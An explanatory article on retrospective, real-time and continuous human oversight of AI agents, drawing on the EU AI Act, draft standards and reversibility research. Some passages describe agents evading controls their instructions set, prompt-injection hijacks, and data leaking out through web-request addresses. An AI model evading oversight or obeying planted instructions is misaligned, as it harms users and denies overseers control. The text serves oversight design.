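# Choosing between retrospective, real-time and continuous human oversight of AI systems

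## What the three modes of oversight are

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as deliberate monitoring and intervention by people to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. They call it deliberate because an organisation has to assign the job to somebody, train that person and give them authority. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, an employee who reads every log entry but cannot change anything adds very little.

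People can review an AI system's actions afterwards (retrospective oversight), approve or stop actions as they happen (real-time oversight), or monitor the system as a whole over weeks and months (continuous oversight). The choice is often not urgent for a system that only makes recommendations, because a person still decides whether to act on them. AI agents remove that person, because they plan steps and carry them out themselves through tools such as email, payment or database interfaces. An agent with access to the payment system can send a mistaken refund, while a chatbot can only draft one.

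*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside software, performs intermediate steps without asking for approval each time, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan according to the results. Agents range from those that ask for confirmation at every step to those that run long chains of actions alone. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does not define agents but regulates them under the broader term "AI systems".

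### Three questions that separate the modes

Three questions are enough to tell the modes apart: what people watch, when they can act, and what they can still change.

| Mode | What people watch | When they can act | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | Particular actions that the system has completed | After the action | Effects that somebody can still undo, and the rules for future actions |
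| Real-time oversight | One particular action | Before or during the action | The action itself |
| Continuous monitoring | The behaviour of the whole system | At any time while the system runs | What the system does next |

A hypothetical online furniture shop uses an AI agent to answer complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, decides whether a refund is due, issues it if so, and emails the customer. When the shop changes its delivery terms, the agent misreads the new text and starts issuing delivery refunds that the shop does not owe.

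Under retrospective review, an employee opens Tuesday's log on Wednesday morning, reads a sample of the refunds and finds the mistake. She can correct the agent's instructions, write to the customers and perhaps recover some of the money, but she cannot undo emails that people have already read. The value of her review depends on whether she can repair the damage before it becomes permanent.

Real-time oversight would have involved her earlier. Suppose the shop requires an approval prompt for every refund above €100, which is a request that holds one action until a person allows or refuses it. She sees the order, the amount and the agent's reason, and she can lower the amount or refuse the refund before any money moves. Real-time oversight also includes stopping something that has already begun. If she halts a batch of 80 refunds after the thirtieth, the agent doesn't issue the other fifty.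 If she is at lunch, a refund that needs her approval waits until she returns, but the batch runs to the end.

For continuous monitoring, the shop charts refunds per hour and the share of complaints that end in a refund. At eleven on Tuesday that share jumps from 20% to 60%, and the employee pauses the agent. She can spot the problem from the jump without looking at individual refunds, each of which might have seemed reasonable. Pausing the agent prevents more wrong payments but doesn't correct those made between nine and eleven, so somebody still has to review them.

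One person can move between modes within a minute at the same screen. If the jump in the chart leads the employee to open a pending refund and refuse it, she has gone from continuous monitoring to real-time oversight. A live dashboard allows real-time oversight only if the shop has added some way to hold or stop a particular payment. Without that, the dashboard is still easily mistaken for real-time oversight because its figures update in real time.

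### Irreversible actions and the condition attached to them

Nannini and colleagues, whose paper maps EU law onto AI agents, connect these modes to actions that nobody can take back. They write that three modes "may be structurally necessary": retrospective, meaning review after the fact; real-time, meaning monitoring and intervening while an action runs; and continuous, meaning ongoing monitoring of the system. They then give four examples of irreversible actions:

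- sending emails to third parties
- executing financial transactions
- modifying production databases, the live databases on which a business runs
- deploying code to live systems

They argue that retrospective oversight alone will be insufficient for agents that do such things if the risk management process has found that the irreversibility of the outcome leads to an unacceptable residual risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures.

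The condition makes the claim much more modest. Without it, every agent with an email account would need a person to approve its messages, which would make most such agents pointless. An agent that emails a customer the wrong delivery date has done something irreversible, but the shop may sensibly decide that a daily check is enough. Emailing a medical file to the wrong address is also irreversible, and a daily check would find the breach too late to help the patient. Both agents use the same tool, but the two cases differ in how much harm the mistake does and in who decides how much harm is acceptable.

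Where the condition is met, Nannini and colleagues call for real-time intervention mechanisms such as confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo capabilities where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the organisation using the agent can adjust. An undo capability gives a reviewer more time to repair an action but doesn't help anyone stop it, so it mainly strengthens retrospective review. If the furniture shop can hold refunds for 24 hours before they leave its account, the employee's Wednesday morning check becomes much more useful and the approval prompt may become unnecessary.

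The paper is also inconsistent about what the third mode is. Its main text lists retrospective, real-time and continuous oversight. Footnote 19, attached to the same discussion, lists "retrospective, real-time, or pre-execution". Another footnote describes a range from audit after the fact, through supervisory monitoring, to active approval before execution. Read literally, the main text omits approval in advance, because it defines real-time oversight as happening during execution, while footnote 19 omits watching the system as a whole.

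Approval prompts fit best under real-time oversight. A prompt concerns one action, reaches a person while they can still prevent it, and lets them refuse. Nannini and colleagues also classify prompts this way in their main text, where their first example of a real-time mechanism is confirmation before high-impact actions. A separate "pre-execution" mode would have the one advantage of distinguishing actions that wait for a person's approval from actions a person must interrupt while they are running. That difference is important when building real-time oversight, but it doesn't change what people watch or what they can change. Continuous monitoring differs in both respects, so it needs its own mode.

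The claim is an interpretation by a group of researchers and compliance specialists. They infer from the AI Act's requirements what any compliant system would need. They report that, as of early 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission's body for supervising AI, had published no guidance specifically on agents.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The legal duty from which Nannini and colleagues reason is Article 14 of the Act. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A provider is the organisation that develops a system or places it on the market, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people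 who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
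- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The Article does not mention the three modes, but each would be useful for different tasks. Detecting anomalies is largely a matter of continuous monitoring. Overriding an output before it takes effect, or pressing the stop button, requires real-time oversight. An overseer can reverse an output retrospectively, but only if the output is reversible. If an agent has sent a confidential document to a stranger, for example, the overseer has the legal power to reverse that action but no way to do it.

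Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", and the abilities in the list apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider therefore does not have to require human approval for everything a system does. Nannini and colleagues conclude that the choice of mode follows from the assessment of residual risk, which is consistent with this wording. For example, it would be strange to demand the same supervision for a system that sorts job applications into folders as for one that rejects applicants.

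The Article does require human checking before anyone acts in one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance from features such as the face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so Nannini and colleagues overstate slightly when they describe the obligation as absolute.

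The Article is limited as a general guide to agents because it covers only high-risk AI systems and addresses only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Nannini and colleagues explain that whether a system is high-risk depends on its field of use, whatever its architecture. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components. It also covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including critical infrastructure, education, recruitment, access to essential services, law enforcement and the administration of justice. An agent that screens CVs is therefore high-risk, while one with much the same software that summarises meeting notes has to meet only transparency duties.

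The furniture shop's agent would normally fall outside Article 14 as well, as would many agents that perform the four irreversible actions. A coding agent that wipes a company's order history can do ruinous damage without being a high-risk system, and Article 14 is not aimed at purely commercial losses. The company still has good reason to ask whether a review the next day can repair what the agent did, but it has to decide for itself which losses it will accept, including financial ones.

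### When the duties begin to apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, the chapter containing Article 14 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. One reason the legislators give for the amendment is that technical standards were prepared late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

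The Act applies to most high-risk systems that a provider places on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. If such a system is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, three months before the amendment, that the essential requirements were already binding. These dates make that description outdated. The requirements were part of an adopted law, and the amendment did not abolish them, but Article 14 will not apply to providers of high-risk agents until the end of 2027 at the earliest. That is too long to wait before deciding who checks the payments an agent is already sending.

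### The draft European standard on human oversight

Article 14 sets out what overseers must be able to do and leaves the engineering to technical standards. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing the standards for the AI Act. The one on human oversight is a draft numbered prEN 18229-3.

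BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British standards body's entry for the draft, gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight of AI systems in any sector. The intended readers are mainly organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The contents page of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, lists three categories of measure:

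- retrospective review measures
- alert-triggered intervention measures
- continuous monitoring measures

Other headings cover the reaction timeframe, the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, overload, limitations on residual risk, and testing for automation bias. Others cover the functions "disregard", "override", "reverse" and "safe state transition", closely following the wording of Article 14. The headings show how the drafters have divided the subject, but they do not create duties.

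Two of the three categories have the same names as modes in Nannini and colleagues' main text, but the middle one has a different name, which could cause confusion. "Real-time" describes when a person acts, while "alert-triggered" describes what prompts the person to get involved. The two often coincide, as when the shop's employee gets a message that a €900 refund is waiting for her. But she can also get an alert that refunds have doubled since Monday, and then she is dealing with the system as a whole. An operator who watches an agent work and stops it on a hunch has intervened in real time without any alert. An organisation that wants to use the draft's vocabulary should therefore not treat the two terms as synonyms.

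Nannini and colleagues place human oversight in prEN 18229-1 because the January 2026 working drafts they relied on still covered it there. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute registered a separate third part, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists as "Transparency and human oversight". By August the title of Part 3 had been shortened to "Human oversight", and DIN now lists Part 1 as just "Logging". Older articles that cite Part 1 for oversight requirements refer to the earlier arrangement.

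DIN published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 for a public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and other interested parties could comment until 7 October. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure for delayed AI standards, under which they skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version. They made that decision before Part 3 existed as a separate project, so it is uncertain whether the procedure covers it. A positive result is not guaranteed either. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that a sister draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed to obtain the required level of approval after its enquiry closed in January. prEN 18229-3 remains a draft that may change until CEN and CENELEC publish a final text, and even then it gives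 no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal.

### Other ways of dividing oversight

Much of the older literature sorts systems by where the human is relative to a loop of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system needs a person's decision before it proceeds. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it runs without a person's decision or supervision. Approval prompts put a human in the loop. Stopping an action in motion and continuous monitoring both put one on the loop, although they involve quite different work. The scheme has no separate category for retrospective review. If an AI agent issues a shop's refunds, humans are out of the loop while it acts, whether the shop audits every refund the next morning or never checks them, so the terms are poorly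 suited to deciding whether later review is enough.

They can also make weak oversight look stronger than it is. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) point out that a human in the loop may be someone whose job is to approve a decision that the computer has in effect already made. The person ticks a box, and the organisation neither expects nor supports independent judgement. Manheim and Homewood argue that such a design can still work, but that whoever builds it needs to give a substantive argument that it does.

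Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers by the overseer's task. In the real-time layer, overseers handle single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, they review performance across many cases, which leads to changes such as retraining the model or redesigning the work around it. In the compliance layer, they enforce legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining. One person can work in more than one layer, and overseers can pass problems on. For example, a radiologist who keeps correcting the same error can report it to the developers.

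This scheme is better than the loop at showing who should receive which information, but it uses "continuous" differently from the three modes. Gaube and colleagues describe their real-time layer as "continuous monitoring of the task layer in real-time", meaning that the overseer never stops looking. In the three modes, continuous oversight means observing the system's behaviour as a whole, which is closer to their systemic layer. They also don't give retrospective review its own layer. Developers in the systemic layer may study data from the past few weeks, but they do so to prevent future harm, and nobody in that layer has the specific job of finding yesterday's wrong refund and getting the money back.

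Manheim and Homewood instead distinguish control from oversight. Control is operational, happens before or while the system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either belongs to policy and governance or happens after the event, and it often serves to detect failures, remedy them or create incentives against repeating them. Under these definitions, an approval prompt is mostly control and retrospective review is clearly oversight. Article 14 uses "human oversight" for both, since its list includes the stop button.

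The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood themselves recognise "active oversight", in which people monitor a system in real time and intervene. They also describe an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as an outside overseer who catches the factory's mistakes, or as part of a larger system that controls what leaves the building. The inspector does the same work under either description, and management chooses between them when it documents the arrangement.

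Their distinction is most useful for continuous monitoring. They classify anomaly detection as preventive oversight in which people are not involved until they receive an alert, and they insist that all preventive oversight depends on some means of control. In the furniture shop, the chart of refunds protects the shop only if the employee who sees the jump at eleven o'clock has a working pause button and the authority to press it. Otherwise, she only learns about Tuesday's losses a day earlier than the reviewer would have.

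## Finding which actions can be undone, and for how long

### The action inventory

The first job is to make a list. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's compliance work rests on an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. A company whose agent falls outside the high-risk category needs the same list, because it can't work out how long an action stays reversible before it knows that the agent can take it. Part of the furniture shop's list might look like this:

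| Action | System it touches | People it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Customer database | The customer, if the data leaves the shop |
| Issue a refund | Payment service | The customer and the shop's accounts staff |
| Send an email | Email account | The customer, and anyone who gets the message by mistake |
| Change a delivery address | Order system | The customer, the warehouse staff and the driver |
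| Delete a document | Shared drive | Every colleague who uses the document |

The last column is the easiest to leave incomplete. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, distinguish affected people from the person or institution that delegates work to an agent, because affected people may suffer the consequences without having delegated or operated anything. They therefore need their own way to hear about a mistake, contest it and get a remedy. This also helps the shop, since a customer may notice that their sofa is going to the wrong town before any reviewer does.

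An action belongs on the list if the agent's permissions allow it, even when its instructions forbid it. If its login to the shared drive allows permanent deletion, for example, permanent deletion goes on the list. Instructions only make an action less likely, and an agent can misread them, as the shop's agent did with its instructions about delivery refunds. More worryingly, Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent may get round a control its instructions clearly tell it to respect. A language model has learned from many examples of people and organisations evading oversight, and later training may even have rewarded evasion. They want the limits set outside the model, in the systems that grant or refuse access.

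A model's skill does not determine which actions belong on the list either. Zhu and Cai point out that a weak model can hold broad credentials and a model that reasons well may have no authority to act at all. The reliable way to remove an action from the list is to take away the permission it requires. An assistant that only summarises email needs permission to read messages, but not to send or delete them.

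Tool names and labels can mislead whoever compiles the inventory. For *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. Some tools do different things depending on the details of the request. For example, a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual command for reading, can call a function that changes data. Makers also label many tools with hints such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes of reversibility, the result differed from the registry's label for 118 of 481 tools. They treat unclassified calls as irreversible by default, which is a sensible rule for the inventory as well.

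### The timing test

Each action on the list has an undo window, the time after the action during which people can still remove its effects. Later review can prevent lasting harm only if the repair is complete before that window closes:

**time to notice + time to decide + time to repair ≤ undo window**

The left side is the reaction time. Suppose the shop's agent moves a shared document to the bin, which keeps it for 30 days (720 hours). An employee starts reading the agent's log at nine each morning and takes an hour to finish. In the worst case, the agent bins the document just after she starts, so she finds the entry up to 25 hours later. She then spends two hours reaching the document's owner to ask whether anyone still needs it, and ten minutes restoring it. The reaction time is a little over 27 hours, well within the 720-hour limit. With a weekly review it would be about 171 hours,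 which is still soon enough. With a review every 30 days, she would be about three hours too late.

Now suppose the agent deletes a document at once and nobody has a copy. The undo window is zero, and the daily review misses it by 27 hours. If the employee reads the log every hour instead, she misses it by about four hours. Even an alarm one second after the deletion would be too late. Faster review shortens the time to notice, but no review of a completed action can bring the total to zero, and in this case nothing can be repaired anyway. The loss can only be prevented by something that happens before the deletion.

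Faster review is most valuable when the window for undoing an action is short but greater than zero. If the bin kept documents for only 12 hours, the daily review would save only those that the agent had deleted in the roughly nine hours before the employee started, because she needs about three hours from when she starts. If deletions were spread evenly over the day, that would be a little over a third of them. Reviewing every eight hours would save them all, because the longest delay between deletion and recovery would be about 11 hours.

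It is easy to be too optimistic in these sums. The time to notice ends when somebody recognises the mistake, which may be long after they have scrolled past it. A "daily" review that skips the weekend leaves a gap of 72 hours between Friday's review and Monday's. The window for undoing an action can also be shorter than the configured period. If the agent has permission to empty the bin, it can permanently delete items before the 30 days are up.

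*Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a paper on automated recovery in server software, notes that a reversible action can still cause harm before it is reversed. If the missing document was the contract for a client meeting at eight on Wednesday, the useful window for restoring it ended at eight, so noon is too late.

When an action can't be undone, later review still has value. The employee can remove the permission so that the agent doesn't delete another document, and she can find out who needs to know about the loss or deserves compensation. If the evidence exists, she can also establish who gave the agent that permission and why. A commenter on Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, observes that later documentation can't establish whether a decision was still reversible when a person intervened unless the system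 recorded this at the time.

### How an action becomes irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exactly restoring the state before an action: a full record of that state must exist, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore the state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. If an action fails any of these requirements, the remedy depends on which ones it fails.

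Disclosure is the hardest action to deal with. A sender can delete a public message, but anyone who has read it still knows what it said. Backups don't help, because they only restore lost data. People may read the message within seconds, and the sender often can't tell whether they have, so it is prudent to treat the window for undoing a disclosure as zero. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message.

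Other people may also act on the mistake. If the agent enters the wrong delivery address for a sofa, the shop can fix the mistake by correcting the record before the van is loaded. After that, the record is still easy to correct, but doing so doesn't by itself stop the sofa from going to the wrong address. The window for undoing the mistake therefore ends when the next person or automated process relies on the wrong information. The software's undo function doesn't show when that happens, so whoever compiles the inventory has to ask the warehouse when it prints its delivery lists.

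Destroying the only copy is an easier problem, because a second copy made before the agent acts solves it. Waghmare and Sufi let a backup move an action to a milder class only if the system confirms before the call that the backup exists.

Finally, restoring a computer system may not undo harm to a person. If an agent cancels a patient's appointment and the patient's condition worsens, rebooking restores the calendar but leaves the patient worse off. Such an action can formally meet all three requirements, so there is good reason for the inventory to list affected people as well as systems.

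The requirement about authority mostly affects how long a repair takes. An agent that removes an administrator's access may leave a complete log of that access, but only another administrator can restore it. If the only other administrator is on a flight, the repair has to wait until she lands.

### Undo and compensation

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) formally defines three classes of action. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹, so that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can bring about an acceptable state. The paper's examples are sending a correction after an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive, as with a settled financial transaction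 or the deletion of unique data without a backup.

The idea of compensation comes from databases. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, trace it to "sagas", in which designers break a long transaction into small ones and give each a compensating operation that reverses its side effects. Waghmare and Sufi use a similar scale with one more step, for actions that somebody can reverse only with difficulty:

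| Class | What recovery takes | Tools in the registry |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | 31 |
| Compensable | A further action, at a limited and known cost, that reaches an acceptable state | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | 39 |
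| Irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | 115 |

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent message compensable, while Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible because it discloses something. Either can be right, depending on the message. A second email largely repairs a wrong delivery date, but not a misdirected medical file. If the agent handles both kinds of message, the inventory needs separate rows for them instead of a single row for "send an email". Even where compensation works, the first email remains sent, so the action is still irreversible in the sense that its effects haven't been fully removed. Compensation changes how much harm is left, which affects the decision about acceptable risk.

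The difference between compensating for an action and fully undoing it is sometimes trivial. When Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, a small database program, and then deleted it, an empty internal table stayed behind. Strictly speaking, the deletion was compensation, but the leftover table would matter to few people.

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what its user wants, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. If the action is irreversible, nothing can fully satisfy the user. The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that a better model, though it may make fewer mistakes, "cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered". Recovery gets easier only if somebody changes the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function,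 or rearranges the work so that irreversible steps come late.

### When reversible steps add up

Classifying actions one at a time misses some irreversible results. Deleting either the original data or its backup does no lasting damage while the other copy exists. An agent that deletes both has destroyed the data, even though the inventory listed each deletion as harmless.

Disclosure can build up in the same way. An agent reads a customer's file, which changes nothing. It then opens a web page, which also looks like reading. But the address it requests can contain text from the file, and whoever runs the website receives that text. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore tracks the session. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any later call that could carry data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list.

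The test of the session rule used 2,158 recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, some of which contained planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and could be traced to a particular action. The session rule would have held that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have held it in 18. The session rule would have caught the other 11 because it treats web requests as possible leaks. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have paused the agent 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. Because the runs were recordings, the test can't show what the agents or their users would have done after a pause.

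Undoing an agent's action can also erase other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the saved version of the whole file. This erased both edits in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions paragraph by paragraph removed only the agent's edit, but where both had changed the same line, a person had to decide. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents at work, warns that reversing one agent's actions may require coordination with other agents whose actions are interleaved with them. Even with a 30-day version history, then, a clean undo may be possible for only an afternoon, until colleagues start building on the changed document.

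### How often agents take irreversible actions

The best available estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reports that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from the traffic of companies that build on its Claude models, and had Claude classify each call from the surrounding context.

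Claude judged each call in isolation, so the figure doesn't account for reversible steps that add up to an irreversible result. The study also couldn't separate real use from tests, and it covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Almost half the calls came from software engineering, where agents read and edit files repeatedly, and Anthropic notes that sampling by call gives such work extra weight. An agent that answers complaints all day will have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

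Even when few calls are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include at least one. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-call tasks would include one or more (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In reality, irreversible actions cluster in certain jobs, so many tasks contain none and some contain dozens.

In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, by contrast, 115 of 536 tools (21%) are labelled irreversible. This figure is compatible with the earlier one because it counts tools rather than uses, and an agent may read 200 files before it sends one email. The labels are also drafts, and 21% may well be too low. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, 67 were more severe and six were milder.

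The same distinction weakens a measure that Zhai and colleagues propose, the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or allow an exact undo. They use it to estimate how many costly actions to expect in a run, which works only if the agent uses all its tools equally often. The shop still needs the inventory to choose its oversight, because neither percentage shows which of its own agent's actions are irreversible or how often the agent takes them.

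### Making the undo window longer

How long an action can be undone is partly a design decision. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early and influential case for designing around this in *GoEX*, which described software for running the actions that a language model proposes. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. Patil and colleagues argued that checking the result afterwards is often much easier, because code is hard to understand by reading it. They compared this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, but conceded that for an audit report one might prefer to check the process. To make checking afterwards tolerable, they proposed an undo function, and "damage confinement" for actions that can't be undone.

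To make actions reversible in GoEX, developers could supply pairs of actions and reversals, or a language model could write the reversal itself. The software recorded which reversals had worked so that, as Patil and colleagues put it, the model could "be wrong at most once". One such error is acceptable for a file with a backup, but not for the only copy of a customer database. They gave deleting a Slack message as an example of undo, although other people may have read it by then. They acknowledged that nobody can unsend an email after some time has passed. The paper presents a design and does not measure how often the undo worked.

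The methods GoEX drew on are still the main ones. Versioning keeps earlier states, so an overwritten file can be recovered. GoEX used Git, a program that records successive versions of files, and for email it proposed saving a copy before deleting a message. With databases, it could leave a change uncommitted until the user accepted it or rolled it back, which gave a firm guarantee but slowed the work. Staging lets people see a result before it takes effect. Patil and colleagues suggested that more services should offer "dry runs", which preview a command's effect without carrying it out.

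Delaying an action gives people time to cancel it. A 24-hour hold on the shop's refunds does this, but under the timing test it is slightly too short for a daily review. A refund issued just after nine on Tuesday is paid just after nine on Wednesday, while the employee is still reading the log. If reading takes an hour and deciding takes two, the hold has to last more than 27 hours, or more than 75 if nobody works at the weekend. Customers with valid refunds have to wait just as long. A delayed action also goes ahead if nobody reviews it, unlike one that requires approval.

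Limits on damage reduce what can go wrong within the window without changing its length. If the agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to €100 each, the shop can lose no more than €2,000 a day to a mistake. If the shop takes 27 hours to react, the agent can draw on two days' allowances, so the shop could lose up to €4,000. GoEX limited damage more crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and giving the agent credentials for that service only. A request to send a Slack message therefore didn't give the agent access to the bank account.

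*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that delays some actions and automatically reverses others if the task fails. In its example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix lets the reservations go through at once because the agent can cancel them, but it holds the email until the whole booking has succeeded. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

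Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the task failed and the message should never have been sent. Atomix, which holds messages back, released none of them. Compensating after the fact let out 400, and returning to a saved checkpoint and retrying let out 200. In a parallel test Atomix delivered all 500 valid messages, so it wasn't simply blocking everything. Two older techniques that also hold messages back did equally well but needed more code for each tool.

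The protection depends heavily on the inventory. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of 500 messages were wrongly sent. Atomix also cannot hold a call that bypasses its connection to the tool. If a task ends with two irreversible actions, the first may succeed and the second fail. Atomix responds to technical failures, but the furniture shop's agent made its mistake without one. If every step of a wrong refund succeeded, Atomix would release the confirmation. Mohammadi and colleagues leave judgements about content to an additional check, which a developer can set to run just before Atomix releases an action.

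### How well undo works in practice

Much recent work on rollback restores the agent's own state rather than undoing its effects on the world. *ChronoMem* (2026), a system for agents' long-term memory, saves a snapshot at every change and lets a user ask for an earlier one in ordinary language, but it doesn't try to reverse effects on outside services. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for long tasks, restores the agent's working context together with its environment, and remembers the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. This is useful when the environment is a set of files the system controls, but not when the agent has changed something outside that control, such as a customer's inbox. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that research concentrates on accumulating and retrieving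 information, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

Evidence from actual use suggests that recovery mechanisms seldom restore a run fully. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, searched public reports on 50 systems for running agents, most of them coding tools, and found 128 cases in which somebody had relied on a recovery mechanism in real work. The mechanisms included undo functions, saved checkpoints, approval steps and logs. The run recovered fully in 19 cases and partly in 54. The mechanism failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in ten. Rollback achieved full recovery in one of 15 cases, and resuming from a checkpoint in one of 27.

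Several of these mechanisms worked as designed, but the user still lost something. A user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. In another tool, Kilo Code, the undo reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. None of the 38 systems in practical use offered compensation for effects that an agent had caused in outside services, although three research prototypes had tested it.

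Hapuarachchi stresses that the counts are not failure rates. For 98 of the 128 cases, the only evidence from users was reports on GitHub, where people write about problems but seldom about an undo that worked. The counts are still a reason not to copy an undo window from a product's documentation into the timing test.

Waghmare and Sufi's controlled experiments also show that undo functions can fail to restore everything. The documented way to reverse a Git commit, a saved set of changes, worked in ordinary cases, but during an unfinished merge it lost the record that a merge was under way. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a simple text field in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari, and a draft in a richer editor was lost in all three. A shop that plans to rely on an undo function should therefore have a colleague edit a test document before trying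 the undo, time the whole repair, and treat it as failed if the colleague's edits are lost.

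## Using residual risk to choose a mode

The undo window shows whether a reviewer could repair a mistake in time, but not whether the mistake is common or serious enough to justify having a reviewer. That depends on the residual risk, which a company can estimate only after it has decided what the agent is allowed to do.

Recruitment is a useful example because the harm falls on people outside the company, and the company can repair it only for a limited time. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to screen job applications and send rejections. Such an agent is high-risk under the AI Act. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical screening process, studied together with a bank. Software extracts information from the CV and the job description, scores how well they match, and ranks the applicants. A recruiter then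 reads the shortlist and makes the final decision. The recruiter never sees applicants whom the software wrongly leaves out, so that decision doesn't protect them.

### The order of the assessment

The AI Act's rules on risk management are on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. For the recruitment agent, they amount to five steps:

1. Identify the harm. A qualified applicant loses the chance of a job, and a pattern of such mistakes may be discrimination.
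2. Estimate its likelihood and severity, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider can reasonably foresee, such as recruiters using the agent for a kind of job it was never tested on.
3. Remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible.
4. Estimate what remains.
5. Judge whether that is acceptable. If it isn't, add controls such as human oversight, give the deployer the information and training it needs, and estimate again.

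The provider has to repeat these steps throughout the system's life, using data from actual use. The judgement in the last step covers both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system. An agent's risk of wrongful rejections and its risk of leaking applicants' data could therefore each be acceptable, but the two combined could still be too high.

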